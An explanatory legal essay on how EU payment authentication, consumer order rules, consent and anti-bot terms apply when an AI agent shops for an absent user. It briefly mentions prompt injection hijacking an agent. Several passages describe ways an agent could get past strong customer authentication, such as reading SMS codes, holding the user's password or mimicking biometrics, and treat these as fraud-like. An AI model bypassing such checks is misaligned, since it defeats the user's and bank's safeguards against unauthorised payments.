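# Laws that require a human to act: payment authentication, signatures, consent and anti-bot terms when an AI agent acts instead

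## What it means for a rule to require a human at the moment of acting

Many laws and contracts assume that a person is present when something happens. For example, a bank holds an online payment until its customer approves it, and a shop in the EU must get its buyer to press a clearly worded button. A human-presence rule is one that people can satisfy only by doing something themselves at the time of the act. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as filling in forms or buying things, towards a goal set by a person (the user). Human-presence rules can be hard to apply to AI agents because the user may be somewhere else, or asleep, while the agent works.

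Agents already shop at some scale. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026), a talk written for Nordic merchants, cites figures from Meta and Visa. Meta reported in October 2026 that shopping was the most common use of its Muse agent, with purchases averaging over $200, and that 10 million people in the US had downloaded the app in 40 days. Visa had announced in July that agents were making live purchases across Europe, with more than 30 card issuers and merchants taking part.

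In an ordinary purchase of this kind, a user tells an agent to buy running shoes from any shop for up to €100, then goes to bed. During the night the agent finds a pair at €89, and the shop adds €6 for delivery. The €95 total is within the limit, but the user hasn't seen the shoes or the shop and doesn't know about the delivery charge.

### The purchase step by step

An agent first needs access to the shop's website. The shop's terms of use may forbid automated visitors, and in the US a company may also invoke computer-access law, as Amazon did against Perplexity, whose agent shops on Amazon for its users. In August 2026, at a preliminary stage of that case, an appeals court reasoned that it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The court left the ruling in place in September,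 according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Then the shop asks the buyer to accept its terms, usually by ticking a box. Contract law looks for some sign that the buyer agreed to those terms, which for centuries was usually a signature. Most US states have a statute under which an "electronic agent", a program acting without a person's review, can form a contract. The site probably also shows a banner about cookies and tracking. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, consent means a statement or clear affirmative action that indicates the wishes of the person whose data are at stake. The instruction "Buy me running shoes" doesn't indicate whether that person wants to accept or refuse advertising cookies.

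The European Union's *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), known as the Consumer Rights Directive, requires the shop to make the consumer aware of the main features of the goods and the total price directly before the order. The shop must also ensure that the consumer "explicitly acknowledges" a duty to pay. If the consumer orders by pressing a button, it must be labelled "order with obligation to pay" or something equally unambiguous, though shops tend to choose shorter labels such as "pay now", according to Lewis Silkin's *CJEU considers what an online order button should tell consumers* (2024). A shop that breaks this rule cannot hold the consumer to the order. In the example, the €6 delivery charge appears on the last page before the order, which only the agent reads.

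The last step is the payment, which is governed by the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015), the second Payment Services Directive or PSD2. It binds payment service providers, which are banks and other licensed firms that hold payment accounts or carry out payments. Article 97 requires providers across the European Union to apply strong customer authentication (SCA) whenever a payer accesses an account online, initiates an electronic payment, or does anything else remotely that carries a risk of fraud. SCA checks at least two independent elements out of something the person knows, something they possess and something they are. Here, the user who has the PIN and the fingerprint is asleep. Under the European Union's technical standards, the check produces a code that the provider accepts only once.

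PSD2 remains in force. The Payment Services Regulation (PSR) is meant to replace most of it. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on the text on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0. The payments specialist Berryman (2026) pointed out in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that Parliament had not yet voted at the start of November and that nothing in the PSR was law yet.

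### Who takes part in a card payment

When the agent pays with the user's card, the user is the payer. The issuer is the payment service provider that gave the payer the card, typically their bank. The seller's provider, often called the acquirer, handles the seller's card payments. A card network such as Visa or Mastercard carries messages between the two providers and writes rules for them.

When the agent submits the order, the shop sends the card details and the amount, €95, to its provider. The provider forwards the request over the network to the issuer, the issuer approves or declines, and the answer travels back the same way within seconds. Later, the issuer pays the shop's provider through the network, the provider credits the shop after deducting fees, and the issuer charges the payer €95.

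The issuer knows the payer, which is why authentication normally falls to it, and it can see the amount and the name of the shop. The shop can see the order. Neither can see the instruction that the user typed before going to bed. The company that runs the agent has that instruction, but it is not on the traditional list of parties to a payment. The problems that Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) lists for payment service providers include how to verify that an agent is legitimate and whether they can check a payment against the payer's instructions at all. Card networks offer a partial solution, a payment token that replaces the card number, works only for the agent and lets the user set spending controls.

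It also matters who received the user's permission. A gym member who agrees to monthly charges has given permission to the seller. Under the Council's PSR text, such a payment can go ahead without SCA as a merchant-initiated transaction, one that the seller triggers under an earlier agreement with the payer. *An agent's purchase is not an MIT* (Berryman, 2026) argues that a purchase by an agent at the customer's request falls outside this category, because the payer triggered it by saying "buy me this". The PSR text also requires the payer to have given the seller a mandate (a permission recorded in advance), and people who use agents typically give theirs to the agent. The shoe purchase fits that argument closely, because the user said "any shop" and so at bedtime there was no particular shop to give permission to.

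### Four jobs that a person's presence can do

Lawyers were asking why the law requires signatures and paper long before software could make purchases. When the United Nations drafted its Model Law on Electronic Commerce, a template for national statutes, it compiled eleven reasons why national laws require writing. The weightier ones include providing tangible evidence that the parties intended to bind themselves and making them aware of the consequences of a contract, while others concern storage and tax audits. It also listed the purposes of a signature: to identify a person, to make certain that this person took part in the signing, and to associate the person with the content of the document. In 1941, the American legal scholar Lon Fuller had examined formalities through the doctrine of consideration, the requirement in common-law countries that a promise be part of an exchange to be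 binding. As *Bargain or Gift?*, a chapter of a CALI contracts casebook, describes his work, formalities provide evidence, let people choose a binding form for important promises, and can check rash or impulsive action.

Requiring a human to act serves four purposes that matter when an agent makes a purchase: identifying the person, proving that the person wanted this purchase, giving them a chance to stop and think, and deciding who bears a loss.

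Proving who someone is differs from proving what they intended. A fingerprint on a phone is good evidence that the right person is holding it, but much weaker evidence that they read the amount. Payment law treats the two separately. A payment is authorised if the payer consented to it in the way the law or the contract requires, and authentication is only evidence that they did. Requiring a human act can also give the person a chance to stop and think, which is for their benefit and not the bank's or the shop's. Finally, a required act gives the law a convenient way to decide who bears a loss. For example, a consumer may be bound by an order placed with a correctly labelled button, but the shop cannot enforce the order without that label.

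If the user had stayed up and bought the shoes themselves, two actions would have served all four purposes. Pressing "pay now" under a total of €95 is evidence that they want this pair at this price from this shop. It also gives them a chance to notice the delivery charge and close the tab. The fingerprint check that follows identifies the payer and interrupts them a second time. If there is a dispute later, both sides will point to these two actions.

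When an agent makes the purchase, a single human act no longer serves all these functions. The user can prove their identity days earlier, when they connect the card. They express their will in an instruction that covers any running shoes up to €100 but doesn't mention this pair. If they stopped to think, they did so while choosing the limit, without a product in front of them. There may also be no later act on which to base liability for a loss. Suppose delivery had cost €16, bringing the total to €105. The user could say that the agent had broken the limit, while the company behind the agent could say that the limit plainly applied only to the price of the shoes.

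Birch describes the same separation from the merchant's side. Sellers used to ask whether a person was who they said they were and whether the card was theirs. Now they need to know which agent placed the order, for whom it is acting, and whether that person told it to do this. Regulators are also dividing up the problem. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority plans a framework that covers agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). The first three roughly correspond to identity, proof of will and loss, but the customer's pause for thought has no separate heading. In the US, loss has drawn attention first. On 2 December 2026, members of the House of Representatives pressed witnesses on who should pay when an agent exceeds its authority, and the payments company FIS told them to look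 to existing payment rules, according to PYMNTS's *FIS and Adyen Press Congress on AI Liability and Scam Warnings* (2026).

### Confirming, setting limits, reviewing

One option for companies that build shopping agents is to have the user confirm each act. The agent fills the basket, stops at €95 and sends the user a request. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* lists confirmation prompts among the precautions that US providers take, and notes that many platforms still do not let agents run entirely on their own. Confirmation keeps the four jobs close together, so long as the user reads the request before tapping it. It also removes much of the benefit of letting the agent shop overnight, because the shoes may sell out before the user wakes up and confirms.

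The person can also set limits in advance, as the user did with the €100. Freshfields describes a stricter form, a wallet that the user fills beforehand. The agent can spend what is in it without asking, but no more. Such limits contain losses well but do much less to control what the agent buys, since a pair in the wrong size at €95 is still within budget.

The person may instead review the act only afterwards, from a bank statement or from the agent's log of what it did and why. The log may also help the provider, as evidence that the user authorised the agent. Review after the act can't prevent it, so its value depends on how easily the user can undo the act. EU consumers generally have fourteen days to withdraw from an online purchase of goods, such as shoes, but a transfer to a fraudster is much harder to undo. Data protection law may also give the user some rights. Freshfields notes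 that in the UK people generally have a right to know that a firm is using automated decision-making without meaningful human review, and to request a human review of the decision.

Providers can combine these arrangements, for instance by asking for confirmation only above a certain sum. The shoe purchase combines a limit set in advance with any review the user does in the morning.

### Rules that demand a person and rules that assume one

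Whether an arrangement satisfies a rule depends first on whether the rule expressly requires a person or its drafters merely assumed one. These two kinds of rule can look alike because until recently nobody had a reason to spell out the difference.

The order-button rule is closer to an express demand, because it specifies something the consumer must do when ordering. Even so, the duty falls on the shop, and the wording leaves open whether a consumer can use software to acknowledge an obligation to pay. SCA is harder to place. According to Freshfields, it usually involves a human entering a PIN, providing a biometric or responding to a notification, which an agent cannot do in the conventional sense. But Freshfields also finds that none of the current rules explicitly addresses authentication initiated by anything other than a human. This is a gap in the rules, not a prohibition, and firms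 are advised that they may need to seek guidance from regulators.

One way to apply a rule that merely assumes a person is involved is to identify the rule's purpose and accept anything that serves it equally well. The United Nations drafters took this approach to writing requirements, asking only that information be accessible and usable for later reference. Their guide explains that "usable" covers computer processing as well as human use. It also recognizes a possible limit to the approach, suggesting that a state may wish to exclude writing requirements meant to warn people of specific factual or legal risks. That exclusion seems right because a warning works only if someone reads it, while a record can identify a person or preserve evidence even if nobody looks at it.

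The other way is attribution, in which the law treats the agent's act as the user's own. The court in the Amazon case reasoned this way about access to a website, and on Berryman's reading the PSR would have a similar effect on who counts as having triggered a payment. In both, the sleeping user is treated as having acted. Attribution can settle who did something and often who is liable for it. But it does little for a rule meant to make people pause, because a user who is deemed to have acknowledged the €95 still has not seen it.

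## Strong customer authentication and where an agent fails it

Of the rules that require a human to be present, strong customer authentication (SCA) is the most likely to stop the shoe purchase. A bank that has to apply SCA will refuse the payment if nobody completes the check, whatever the user told the agent before going to bed. PSD2 contains the basic requirement, and the technical details are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017), numbered 2018/389.

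### How the check works

Strong customer authentication (SCA) covers risky remote actions as well as payments, so one task can trigger it twice, first when the user connects a card to the agent and again when the agent pays.

The bank then checks at least two elements from different categories, which PSD2 calls knowledge (a PIN or password), possession (a phone or card reader) and inherence (a fingerprint or face). The details printed on a card count as neither knowledge nor possession, according to a 2019 opinion of the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that drafts the technical standards. An agent that has only the user's card number and security code therefore has no valid element.

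The elements must also be independent, so that a breach of one leaves the others reliable. This is harder to ensure when a single phone both receives the bank's messages and reads the fingerprint. The standards require such a device to have separate secure software environments and ways to detect whether someone has altered it.

When both elements are correct, the system generates an authentication code. This is often a cryptographic value that passes between computers without the payer seeing it. The bank accepts each code only once, and nobody should be able to forge one or work out the PIN from it. After no more than five failed attempts in a row, the bank must block further tries, temporarily or permanently.

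Remote payments also require dynamic linking, which ties the authentication code to one amount and one payee. The bank must make the payer aware of both, and any change to either makes the code invalid. This is meant to stop a criminal who intercepts the code for a €95 payment to a shoe shop from using it to send €2,000 to someone else.

### How 3-D Secure does this for cards

Online card payments usually go through 3-D Secure, a protocol maintained by EMVCo, a standards body owned by the large card networks. At checkout, the shop's software sends the card number, the amount, the shop's name and some data about the buyer's device to the card network's directory, which passes the request to the card issuer's authentication server. That server decides whether to challenge the cardholder. In the EU, the issuer can skip the challenge only if the law does not require strong customer authentication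 for that type of payment or grants an exemption.

If there is a challenge, the user's phone shows a request to approve €95 to the shop. The user opens the banking app and scans a fingerprint, and the issuer's server returns a cryptographic value as proof. The shop's provider attaches this value to the ordinary payment request, and the issuer checks the value against the request before approving the payment.

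In the shoe purchase, the agent gets as far as the challenge, which reaches the cardholder's phone at three in the morning. Nobody responds, so after some minutes the session expires and the shop drops the order. 3-D Secure has a variant for absent cardholders called decoupled authentication, in which the issuer contacts the cardholder outside the shopping session and the answer can arrive hours or even days later. It would work here if the shop supported it and were willing to hold the shoes until morning.

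### Why €89 does not cover €95

The user might try authenticating before going to sleep, but the agent will not have chosen a purchase by then. The user has set only a €100 ceiling and allowed any shop, so the bank has no specific amount or payee to link a code to.

Now suppose the agent works quickly and finds the €89 pair while the user is still awake. The user approves €89 to that shop and goes to bed. At the last page the shop adds delivery:

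€89 + €6 = €95

The code is valid only for a payment of €89, so the user must authenticate again to pay €95. It makes no difference that both sums are under €100, because the issuer compares the payment with the amount in the code, not with the user's instruction to the agent.

The standards are more flexible about the amount than this example suggests. When the exact sum of a card payment isn't known in advance, as with a hotel stay or a tank of petrol, the payer can agree to have an exact sum blocked on the card, and the code is specific to that sum. A user who had already picked the shop could in principle authenticate a block of €100, which would cover a final price of €95. The standards also allow one code for a batch of payments, specific to the total and to the listed payees. Both arrangements require the payer to know who will receive the money, so the example is incompatible with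 dynamic linking mainly because it allows "any shop".

### Whether an agent could supply the elements itself

An agent can type a PIN or password as easily as a person can. But PSD2 defines the knowledge factor as something *only* the user knows, and a password that the user has pasted into an agent's settings no longer meets that definition. PSD2 also requires payers to take all reasonable steps to keep their security credentials safe. Giving those credentials to a shopping agent probably breaches this duty unless the bank's terms allow it, and the breach may count against the user if money goes missing.

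The law requires a bank to let a payment initiation service provider, a licensed firm that starts payments from a customer's bank account, rely on the bank's own authentication procedure. An agent company without a licence has no such right. Even when a licensed firm starts the payment, the customer normally authenticates each one, including its amount and payee.

An agent can pass some possession checks more easily than others. Many banks text the payer a one-time code to show that the payer has the phone. An agent that can read the user's messages can copy the code into the form, and the bank will record a success. A passkey is harder for an agent to use. It is a secret cryptographic key, kept on the user's device or synchronised between their devices. The device signs a challenge from the bank with this key, usually after the user has unlocked it with a fingerprint or PIN. An agent on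 a remote server does not have the key, and one running on the phone still has to get past the unlock screen. Copying the key to the agent's server would conflict with the standards, which require measures to prevent replication of possession elements. Giving the agent its own key would provide good evidence of which agent was paying, but not of the payer's involvement.

An agent does not have the user's fingerprint or face. The standards require the equipment to make it very unlikely that someone else could pass as the payer, so an agent that played back a recording of the user's face would be doing what the equipment is meant to block. Some banks also treat behaviour, such as typing rhythm, as inherence. To pass that check, an agent would have to imitate its user, as a fraudster would.

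Sharing two elements with an agent also destroys their independence. If the agent holds the password and can read the text messages, anyone who takes control of the agent gets both. An attacker may take control by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection.

If a payer willingly handed their credentials to an agent, the issuer's server would receive two correct answers and produce a working code, but the argument that this satisfies SCA is weak. SCA's definition rests on things that only the user has, and the code would show only that somebody with access to the user's credentials made the payment, as it would after a successful theft. PSD2's general definition of authentication gives some support for accepting the code, because it covers verifying either the user's identity or the valid use of a payment instrument, and one could argue that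 a willing handover makes the use valid.

### When another firm may perform the check

The issuer can rely on a check carried out by equipment other than its own. When someone pays with a phone wallet, for example, the phone can match the fingerprint. The payments industry calls this delegated authentication. Legally it is a form of outsourcing, and the issuer stays responsible for whether the check meets the standards.

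A company that runs shopping agents could take on the same role. Its app could show the user "€95 to this shop", verify a passkey and a face, and send proof to the issuer. Users wouldn't have to open their banking app and would probably abandon fewer purchases. A person would still have to look at the phone and respond.

In delegated authentication, the bank lets another firm authenticate the customer. A user who asks an agent to buy shoes is delegating a purchase, which does not give the agent company authority to perform the bank's check.

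### Where the PSR stands

The EU has been rewriting these rules since the Commission proposed the PSR in 2023. Parliament and Council negotiators reached a deal in November 2025. Parliament's Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs backed the PSR by 50 votes to 2 on 5 May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). The Council formally adopted it on 29 October, as Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue* reported that day.

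The committee approved the PSR again on 1 December, and Parliament's procedure file lists the final plenary vote for 14 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). Berryman noted that the committee's chair had said in May she would recommend accepting the Council's text unchanged, so an amendment now looks unlikely. As of early December 2026, the PSR is not yet law because it must still pass the plenary vote and then be signed and published.

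Its main rules will apply 21 months after it enters into force, which would be October 2028 if it enters into force in January 2027. Until then, PSD2 and the 2017 standards still govern an agent's purchases.

### What the PSR changes

The compromise text that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in April sets out the rules on strong customer authentication (SCA) in Articles 85 to 89, although the version adopted in October numbers its articles differently. None of these articles mentions AI agents, but several of the changes affect agents.

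Article 85 keeps the three triggers and adds examples of risky remote actions, including ordering the creation or replacement of a "tokenised payment instrument", increasing its spending limits, and changing a password or contact details online. The first example matters most for agents, because a user who connects a card to an agent will generally have to authenticate when the card network issues a payment token for it. The user is present at that moment, so this check causes little difficulty.

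Under the PSR, customers set spending limits with the bank, per transaction or per period, whereas the user typed the €100 limit into the agent. The Portugal Brief explains that raising a bank limit through an app or by phone requires SCA, and that by default the higher limit takes effect only after four hours. The delay is meant to stop fraudsters who talk people into raising their limits, but it would also stop an agent that reached the bank's limit overnight and tried to raise it. If the user also set the bank's limit at €100, a €105 payment would fail even if the agent had misread its instructions.

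For the purchase itself, PSD2 requires SCA where the payer "initiates" an electronic payment, and the PSR where the payer "places a payment order". A recital in the companion directive, PSD3, could be read as extending this to an agent buying the shoes, even if the agent and not the payer places the order. The recital, in the Council of the EU's *Council's position in view of the adoption of the proposal* (2026), describes a payment as starting either with the payee or with the payer "or on his/her behalf". That phrase was probably written for payment initiation firms, but it is broad enough to cover software. The recital also says that once someone places the payment order, the provider checks whether the payer authorised it and applies SCA where required. On this reading, an order placed on the payer's behalf still leads to a check of the payer.

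The dynamic linking requirement is almost unchanged. A remote payment order needs elements that link it to "a specific amount and a specific payee", so the code for €89 will still fail at €95. Banks get some new flexibility to use other security measures of identical effect when a customer pays by holding a phone near a terminal, but this does not help an agent shopping on a website.

The user also cannot avoid SCA by giving the order in a chat window. Mail and telephone orders (MOTO) fall outside SCA if the payer's bank makes other security checks. Berryman (2026), in *Chat and app orders are not MOTO*, rules out treating an instruction to a chatbot as such an order. Under the Council's text, an order must be placed offline to qualify.

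Article 85 also lets a bank use two elements from the inherence category, such as a fingerprint and a face. The bank must first demonstrate to its national authority that the two are fully independent and that the procedure is highly secure. This will be convenient for people who forget passwords, but it makes SCA even harder for an agent to complete, since both elements would come from the user's body or behaviour.

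Article 87 requires the payer's bank to have an outsourcing agreement with any technical service provider that provides and verifies the authentication elements. An agent company would therefore need an agreement with the issuer of each user's card to run the check itself, perhaps through a card network.

Fraud monitoring may also be an obstacle. The compromise text requires banks to monitor for, among other things, signs of malware during authentication and abnormal use of any access device or software the bank has provided. An agent that operated the bank's own app at 3 a.m. for a customer who normally shops at lunchtime could plausibly trigger an alert.

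### Can one authentication cover a later purchase?

The elements of SCA all belong to a person, which is part of the case that SCA cannot fit agents. The PSR's wording supports that case in other places too. Article 88 requires banks to offer every customer, including people with disabilities or low digital skills, a means "which enables them to perform strong customer authentication". A bank must help customers who ask, but the customer still performs the check. The PSR also lets a payer give permission in advance, by authenticating once and then leaving later payments to a seller, or to the payer's own bank acting on a seller's requests. It has no equivalent rule for permission given to an agent, and a court might well conclude from this that payments made by an agent need SCA each time.

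The opposing view is that the user can satisfy SCA once, when delegating. PSD2 allows a payer to consent to a series of payments. The user authenticates while connecting the card, sets limits, and receives a token that works only for this agent. When the agent pays within those limits, the bank relies on a check that the right person completed. Supporters can add that SCA exists to prevent fraud, and that a narrow token with a €100 limit may prevent more of it than a tired person tapping "approve". EU law already accepts something similar for reading an account. Under the compromise text, the bank checks the customer the first time a licensed account information service connects. After that, the service does the checking and need not repeat it until 180 days have passed.

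This second view makes good sense as policy, but the text only partly supports it. Authenticating at the start satisfies the rule on creating a token but not the separate rule on placing a payment order, because the user has not yet approved a specific amount and payee. The account-reading rule also weakens the case for this view, since the same article requires dynamic linking when a licensed firm initiates a payment.

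Whether one authentication is enough therefore depends on the instruction. If the user says "buy this pair from this shop for €95 as soon as my size is back", the payee and amount are both known. The user can authenticate in advance, and the standards set no time limit for the payment that follows. If the shop is known but the price is not, a blocked amount may be enough. If the user asks for "any running shoes up to €100", neither the shop nor the price is known, so one authentication is not enough. The purchase must then wait for the user or qualify for an exception.

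### What the European Banking Authority must decide

The EBA must submit new draft technical standards to the Commission within a year of the PSR's entry into force, covering SCA requirements and exemptions, the content of outsourcing agreements, and fraud monitoring. Article 89 requires the EBA to weigh security against factors such as competition, innovative means of payment, and neutrality between technologies and business models. The EBA must also review the standards regularly in light of technological developments, which would give it a reason to address agents even if the first version does not.

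Article 85 requires a link to an amount and a payee, but the explicit duty to make the payer aware of them comes from the existing standards. The EBA could keep that duty, or it could say whether showing the details to an agent is ever enough. It will also have to decide what an outsourcing agreement must contain, which will affect whether an agent company can realistically take on the check for many banks.

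The EBA cannot replace "a specific amount" with "any amount up to €100", because the wording of the regulation binds it. But it can create exemptions, including from dynamic linking, using criteria that the PSR sets: the risk of fraud, the amount or recurrence of the payment, the channel, and whether the payer is a consumer. A low-value exemption for payments with an agent's token seems possible under those criteria. Banks could ignore it, since the text makes every exemption optional.

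Banks and agent companies may not have long to prepare. If the law enters into force in January 2027, the EBA's draft would be due in January 2028, nine months before the rules apply, and the Commission would still have to adopt it. The EBA's separate guidelines on using two inherence elements would be due in July 2028, three months before the rules apply.

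## Payments that need no fresh authentication

An agent can lawfully pay while its user is asleep if the law does not require the payer to authenticate at that moment. EU law has two kinds of exception to strong customer authentication (SCA). An exemption lets the bank skip SCA for a payment that would normally need it. Payments that the seller initiates, such as a monthly gym fee, fall outside the SCA duty. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets the technical standards for SCA, including the exemptions and their limits.

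### Small payments

Article 16 of the standards lets a bank skip SCA for a remote payment of up to €30 if the payer's previous remote payments since the last SCA total no more than €100, or if there have been no more than five of them. The article joins these two limits with "or", so the bank can apply either one, and a payment does not have to meet both.

The word "previous" matters because it leaves out the payment that the bank is deciding on. Suppose an agent buys household goods at €25 a time, and the user authenticated a payment on the same card just before the run began:

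| €25 purchase | Previous payments | Previous total | Passes the amount counter? | Passes the payment counter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | €0 | Yes | Yes |
| 2nd | 1 | €25 | Yes | Yes |
| 3rd | 2 | €50 | Yes | Yes |
| 4th | 3 | €75 | Yes | Yes |
| 5th | 4 | €100 | Yes | Yes |
| 6th | 5 | €125 | No | Yes |
| 7th | 6 | €150 | No | No |

The fifth purchase passes the amount test because the previous four total exactly €100, which does not exceed the limit. A bank that counts by amount can therefore let five purchases through, worth €125 in all, while a bank that counts by number can let six through, worth €150. If the rule included the current payment, each bank would have to stop one purchase earlier.

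Which counter allows more purchases depends on the price. At €5 each, the amount counter allows 21 and the payment counter still allows six. Above €20 each, the payment counter allows more.

An agent probably does not get its own limits, separate from the user's. In the EBA's *Application of the Low Value Transaction Limits*, a bank asked about family accounts on which the owner lets other people pay. The EBA answered that the limits apply to the account holder, with no separate count for an authorised person, but that the bank must count each payment instrument separately. This leaves open whether an agent's payment token is a separate instrument. If it only stands in for the user's card, the user and the agent share the same limit of €100 or five payments, and each payment the user authenticates on the card resets both the total and the number of payments to zero.

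The EBA has said that only payments the payer successfully initiated need count towards the allowance, though a bank may choose to count failed attempts too. An agent that tries several shops before one accepts the card will therefore not necessarily use up the allowance.

This exemption could cover an agent that restocks washing powder. It cannot cover the shoes, which cost more than three times the limit.

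### Sellers the bank already has on a list

A payer can give the bank a list of trusted payees. Creating or changing the list requires SCA, but the bank may then skip SCA for payments to anyone on it. Article 13 sets no maximum amount, so an agent could spend €950 at a listed shoe shop overnight. The bank must still monitor the payment for fraud.

The shoe purchase could have gone through this way if the user had named three shops and listed them all with the bank before going to bed. With "any shop", the agent may well choose one that is not on the list, and adding it requires SCA, which the user cannot complete while asleep. A large marketplace might solve part of this problem if it receives the payment itself, because a single entry would then let the agent buy from any seller there. But the list contains payees, not products or prices, so the bank would have no record of the user's €100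 limit.

Article 14 contains a narrower exemption for recurring payments, which covers a series of payments of the same amount to the same payee. The payer authenticates when creating the series and when making the first payment, and the bank may skip SCA for the rest. A €12 monthly music subscription qualifies, but if the price rises to €13, the payer has to authenticate the change. A weekly grocery order rarely qualifies, because its total changes from week to week.

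### Payments that the bank scores as low risk

The exemption with the best chance of covering the shoes is transaction risk analysis, in which a provider scores each payment and may skip SCA if the risk is low. It can apply to an unfamiliar shop and to prices well above €30. The provider must keep its own fraud rate at or below a reference rate, which falls as the payments get larger:

| Payment of up to | Reference fraud rate, cards | Reference fraud rate, credit transfers |
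|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The exemption is not available for payments above €500. The provider calculates its fraud rate by dividing the value of its unauthorised or fraudulent remote payments over a rolling 90 days by the value of all its remote payments of the same type. The calculation includes payments that customers authenticated, and fraud even if the money was later recovered. A bank with €1 billion of remote card payments in that period could have up to €1.3 million of fraud and still use the exemption for payments of up to €100. For payments of up to €500, the limit would be €100,000 of fraud.

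At €95 the shoes fall into the lowest band. If a €16 delivery charge had brought the total to €105, the maximum fraud rate allowed for the bank would have been less than half as high.

The bank must also analyse the payment in real time and find none of six warning signs: abnormal spending or behaviour by the payer, unusual information about the device or software, malware, a known fraud scenario, an abnormal location of the payer, or a high-risk location of the payee. A legitimate agent could easily produce several of these, since it may connect from a data centre to pay a shop that the user has never visited. A bank that could recognise the agent, for example by its token, might learn over time that such purchases are normal for this customer. The standards allow for this because they require the bank to compare the payment with the payer's own spending history, but that history would contain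 no agent purchases when the user first starts using an agent.

Agents could also put a bank's exemption at risk. When an agent buys something its user never authorised, the payment counts towards the bank's fraud rate. A bank must tell its national authority immediately if its rate exceeds the reference rate. After two consecutive quarters above the reference rate, it must stop using the exemption for that type and size of payment, including for customers who have never used an agent. It can resume once its rate has been within the limit for a quarter. Banks therefore have a reason to be stricter with agents than the payment amounts alone would justify.

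The remaining exemptions for payments are narrower. Two cover payments at physical terminals, namely contactless payments of up to €50 and transport fares or parking fees paid at unattended machines. A bank may also skip SCA when a customer moves money between their own accounts at that bank, an exemption that an agent managing a household budget could use.

Companies have a further exemption that has no equivalent for consumers, such as the user buying running shoes. Under Article 17, banks may skip SCA for businesses and other legal persons that pay through dedicated processes closed to consumers, if the authorities are satisfied that these processes are at least as secure as PSD2 requires. The article doesn't limit the amount or the payee, so a company whose agent orders office supplies could pay any amount this way, even to a new supplier.

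### Who decides whether to use an exemption

None of these exemptions gives the payer, the agent or the shop a right to avoid SCA. In a card payment, the seller's provider can apply the low-value exemption too, but the EBA has said that the payer's provider, the issuer, always makes the final decision. If the issuer does not accept the exemption, it can require authentication, and the request then goes to the sleeping user's phone.

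The PSR would keep this arrangement. Under the compromise text, a bank that normally uses an exemption may still require SCA for a particular payment after assessing the risk. An agent company can therefore tell users that small or low-risk purchases will often go through overnight, but it cannot guarantee that a particular purchase will.

### Payments that the seller initiates

PSD2 does not define a merchant-initiated transaction. The category comes from the wording of the SCA duty, which applies when the *payer* initiates a payment, and payment firms have disagreed about which payments it covers. A recital in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the April compromise text of the PSR, describes the idea as "diversely understood and applied" and open to abuse.

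The PSR, which is not yet law, would add a definition of seller-initiated payments. The payer must have given the seller a mandate, based on an agreement between them for products or services, to place payment orders using a particular payment instrument, such as a card. The payments must also not need "a specific action of the payer to trigger their initiation by the payee". Article 85 would lift SCA only to the extent that the seller initiates the payments "without any interaction or involvement of the payer".

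Berryman argues that an agent's purchase falls outside this category because of who triggered the payment and who received the mandate. He made this argument in November 2026 about the version the Council adopted in October, which he describes as unchanged in substance from the compromise text.

The legal text supports him most clearly on the mandate. The PSR defines a mandate as authorisation that the payer gives to the payee and to the payer's bank, the latter either directly or through the payee. When the user told the agent to buy shoes, neither the shop nor the bank received anything. The definition does not provide for a third party that holds the permission and picks the payee later.

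Whether the payer triggered the payment depends more on the instruction. Telling the agent at bedtime to "buy me running shoes" is a specific action, and without it no shop would have charged the card that night. If the user had instead told the agent in January to replace the shoes whenever they wore out, and the agent ordered a pair in June, the user would have done nothing specific in June. But the agent would still have had to place an order for the user before the shop could charge. The compromise text's definition of a payment transaction, like the PSD3 recital on payment orders, groups orders placed on the payer's behalf with the payer's own, so an agent that chooses a shop for its user belongs on the payer's side. A court could still hold that an action by the payer's software is not an "action of the payer", but the mandate would remain a problem even if it did.

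### The case for using the route anyway

The law firm Ashurst is more optimistic. Its briefing *AI Powered Payment Agents* finds that a number of uses of payment agents could benefit from existing exceptions to SCA, such as those for trusted payees and merchant-initiated transactions. The firm also reports seeing "novel uses of existing exemptions" in the market. It does not specify which purchases it means, so its description could cover an agent that manages a subscription as well as one that searches for shoes.

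Ashurst and Berryman also discuss different laws. Ashurst discusses PSD2, which doesn't define a merchant-initiated payment. Until the PSR applies, a firm can argue that a purchase is merchant-initiated if the payer authenticated at the outset and the merchant later charged a stored card. But PSD2 already requires SCA when the payer initiates the payment, so it already matters who triggered the purchase. Berryman asked issuers whether they were already receiving agent purchases labelled as merchant-initiated, which suggests that he thought it likely.

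Supporters of the route could argue that Article 85 refers to interaction and involvement, and a user who is asleep has no interaction with the payment when the shop submits it. But the PSR defines initiation broadly, as the steps necessary to prepare a payment, and the user's instruction may well be one of them. The payer's absence is also not enough, because the rule covers only payments that the payee initiates. Sending the card details to its provider does not make the shop the initiator. Shops do that in every online card purchase, so SCA would otherwise hardly ever apply to cards.

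A technical label also cannot establish that a payment needs no fresh authentication. The 3-D Secure protocol lets the seller's side send a certain type of request while the cardholder is away, and one of the codes for that request, "Other payment", could describe an agent's purchase. But Berryman points out that the code only records how the sender classifies the payment.

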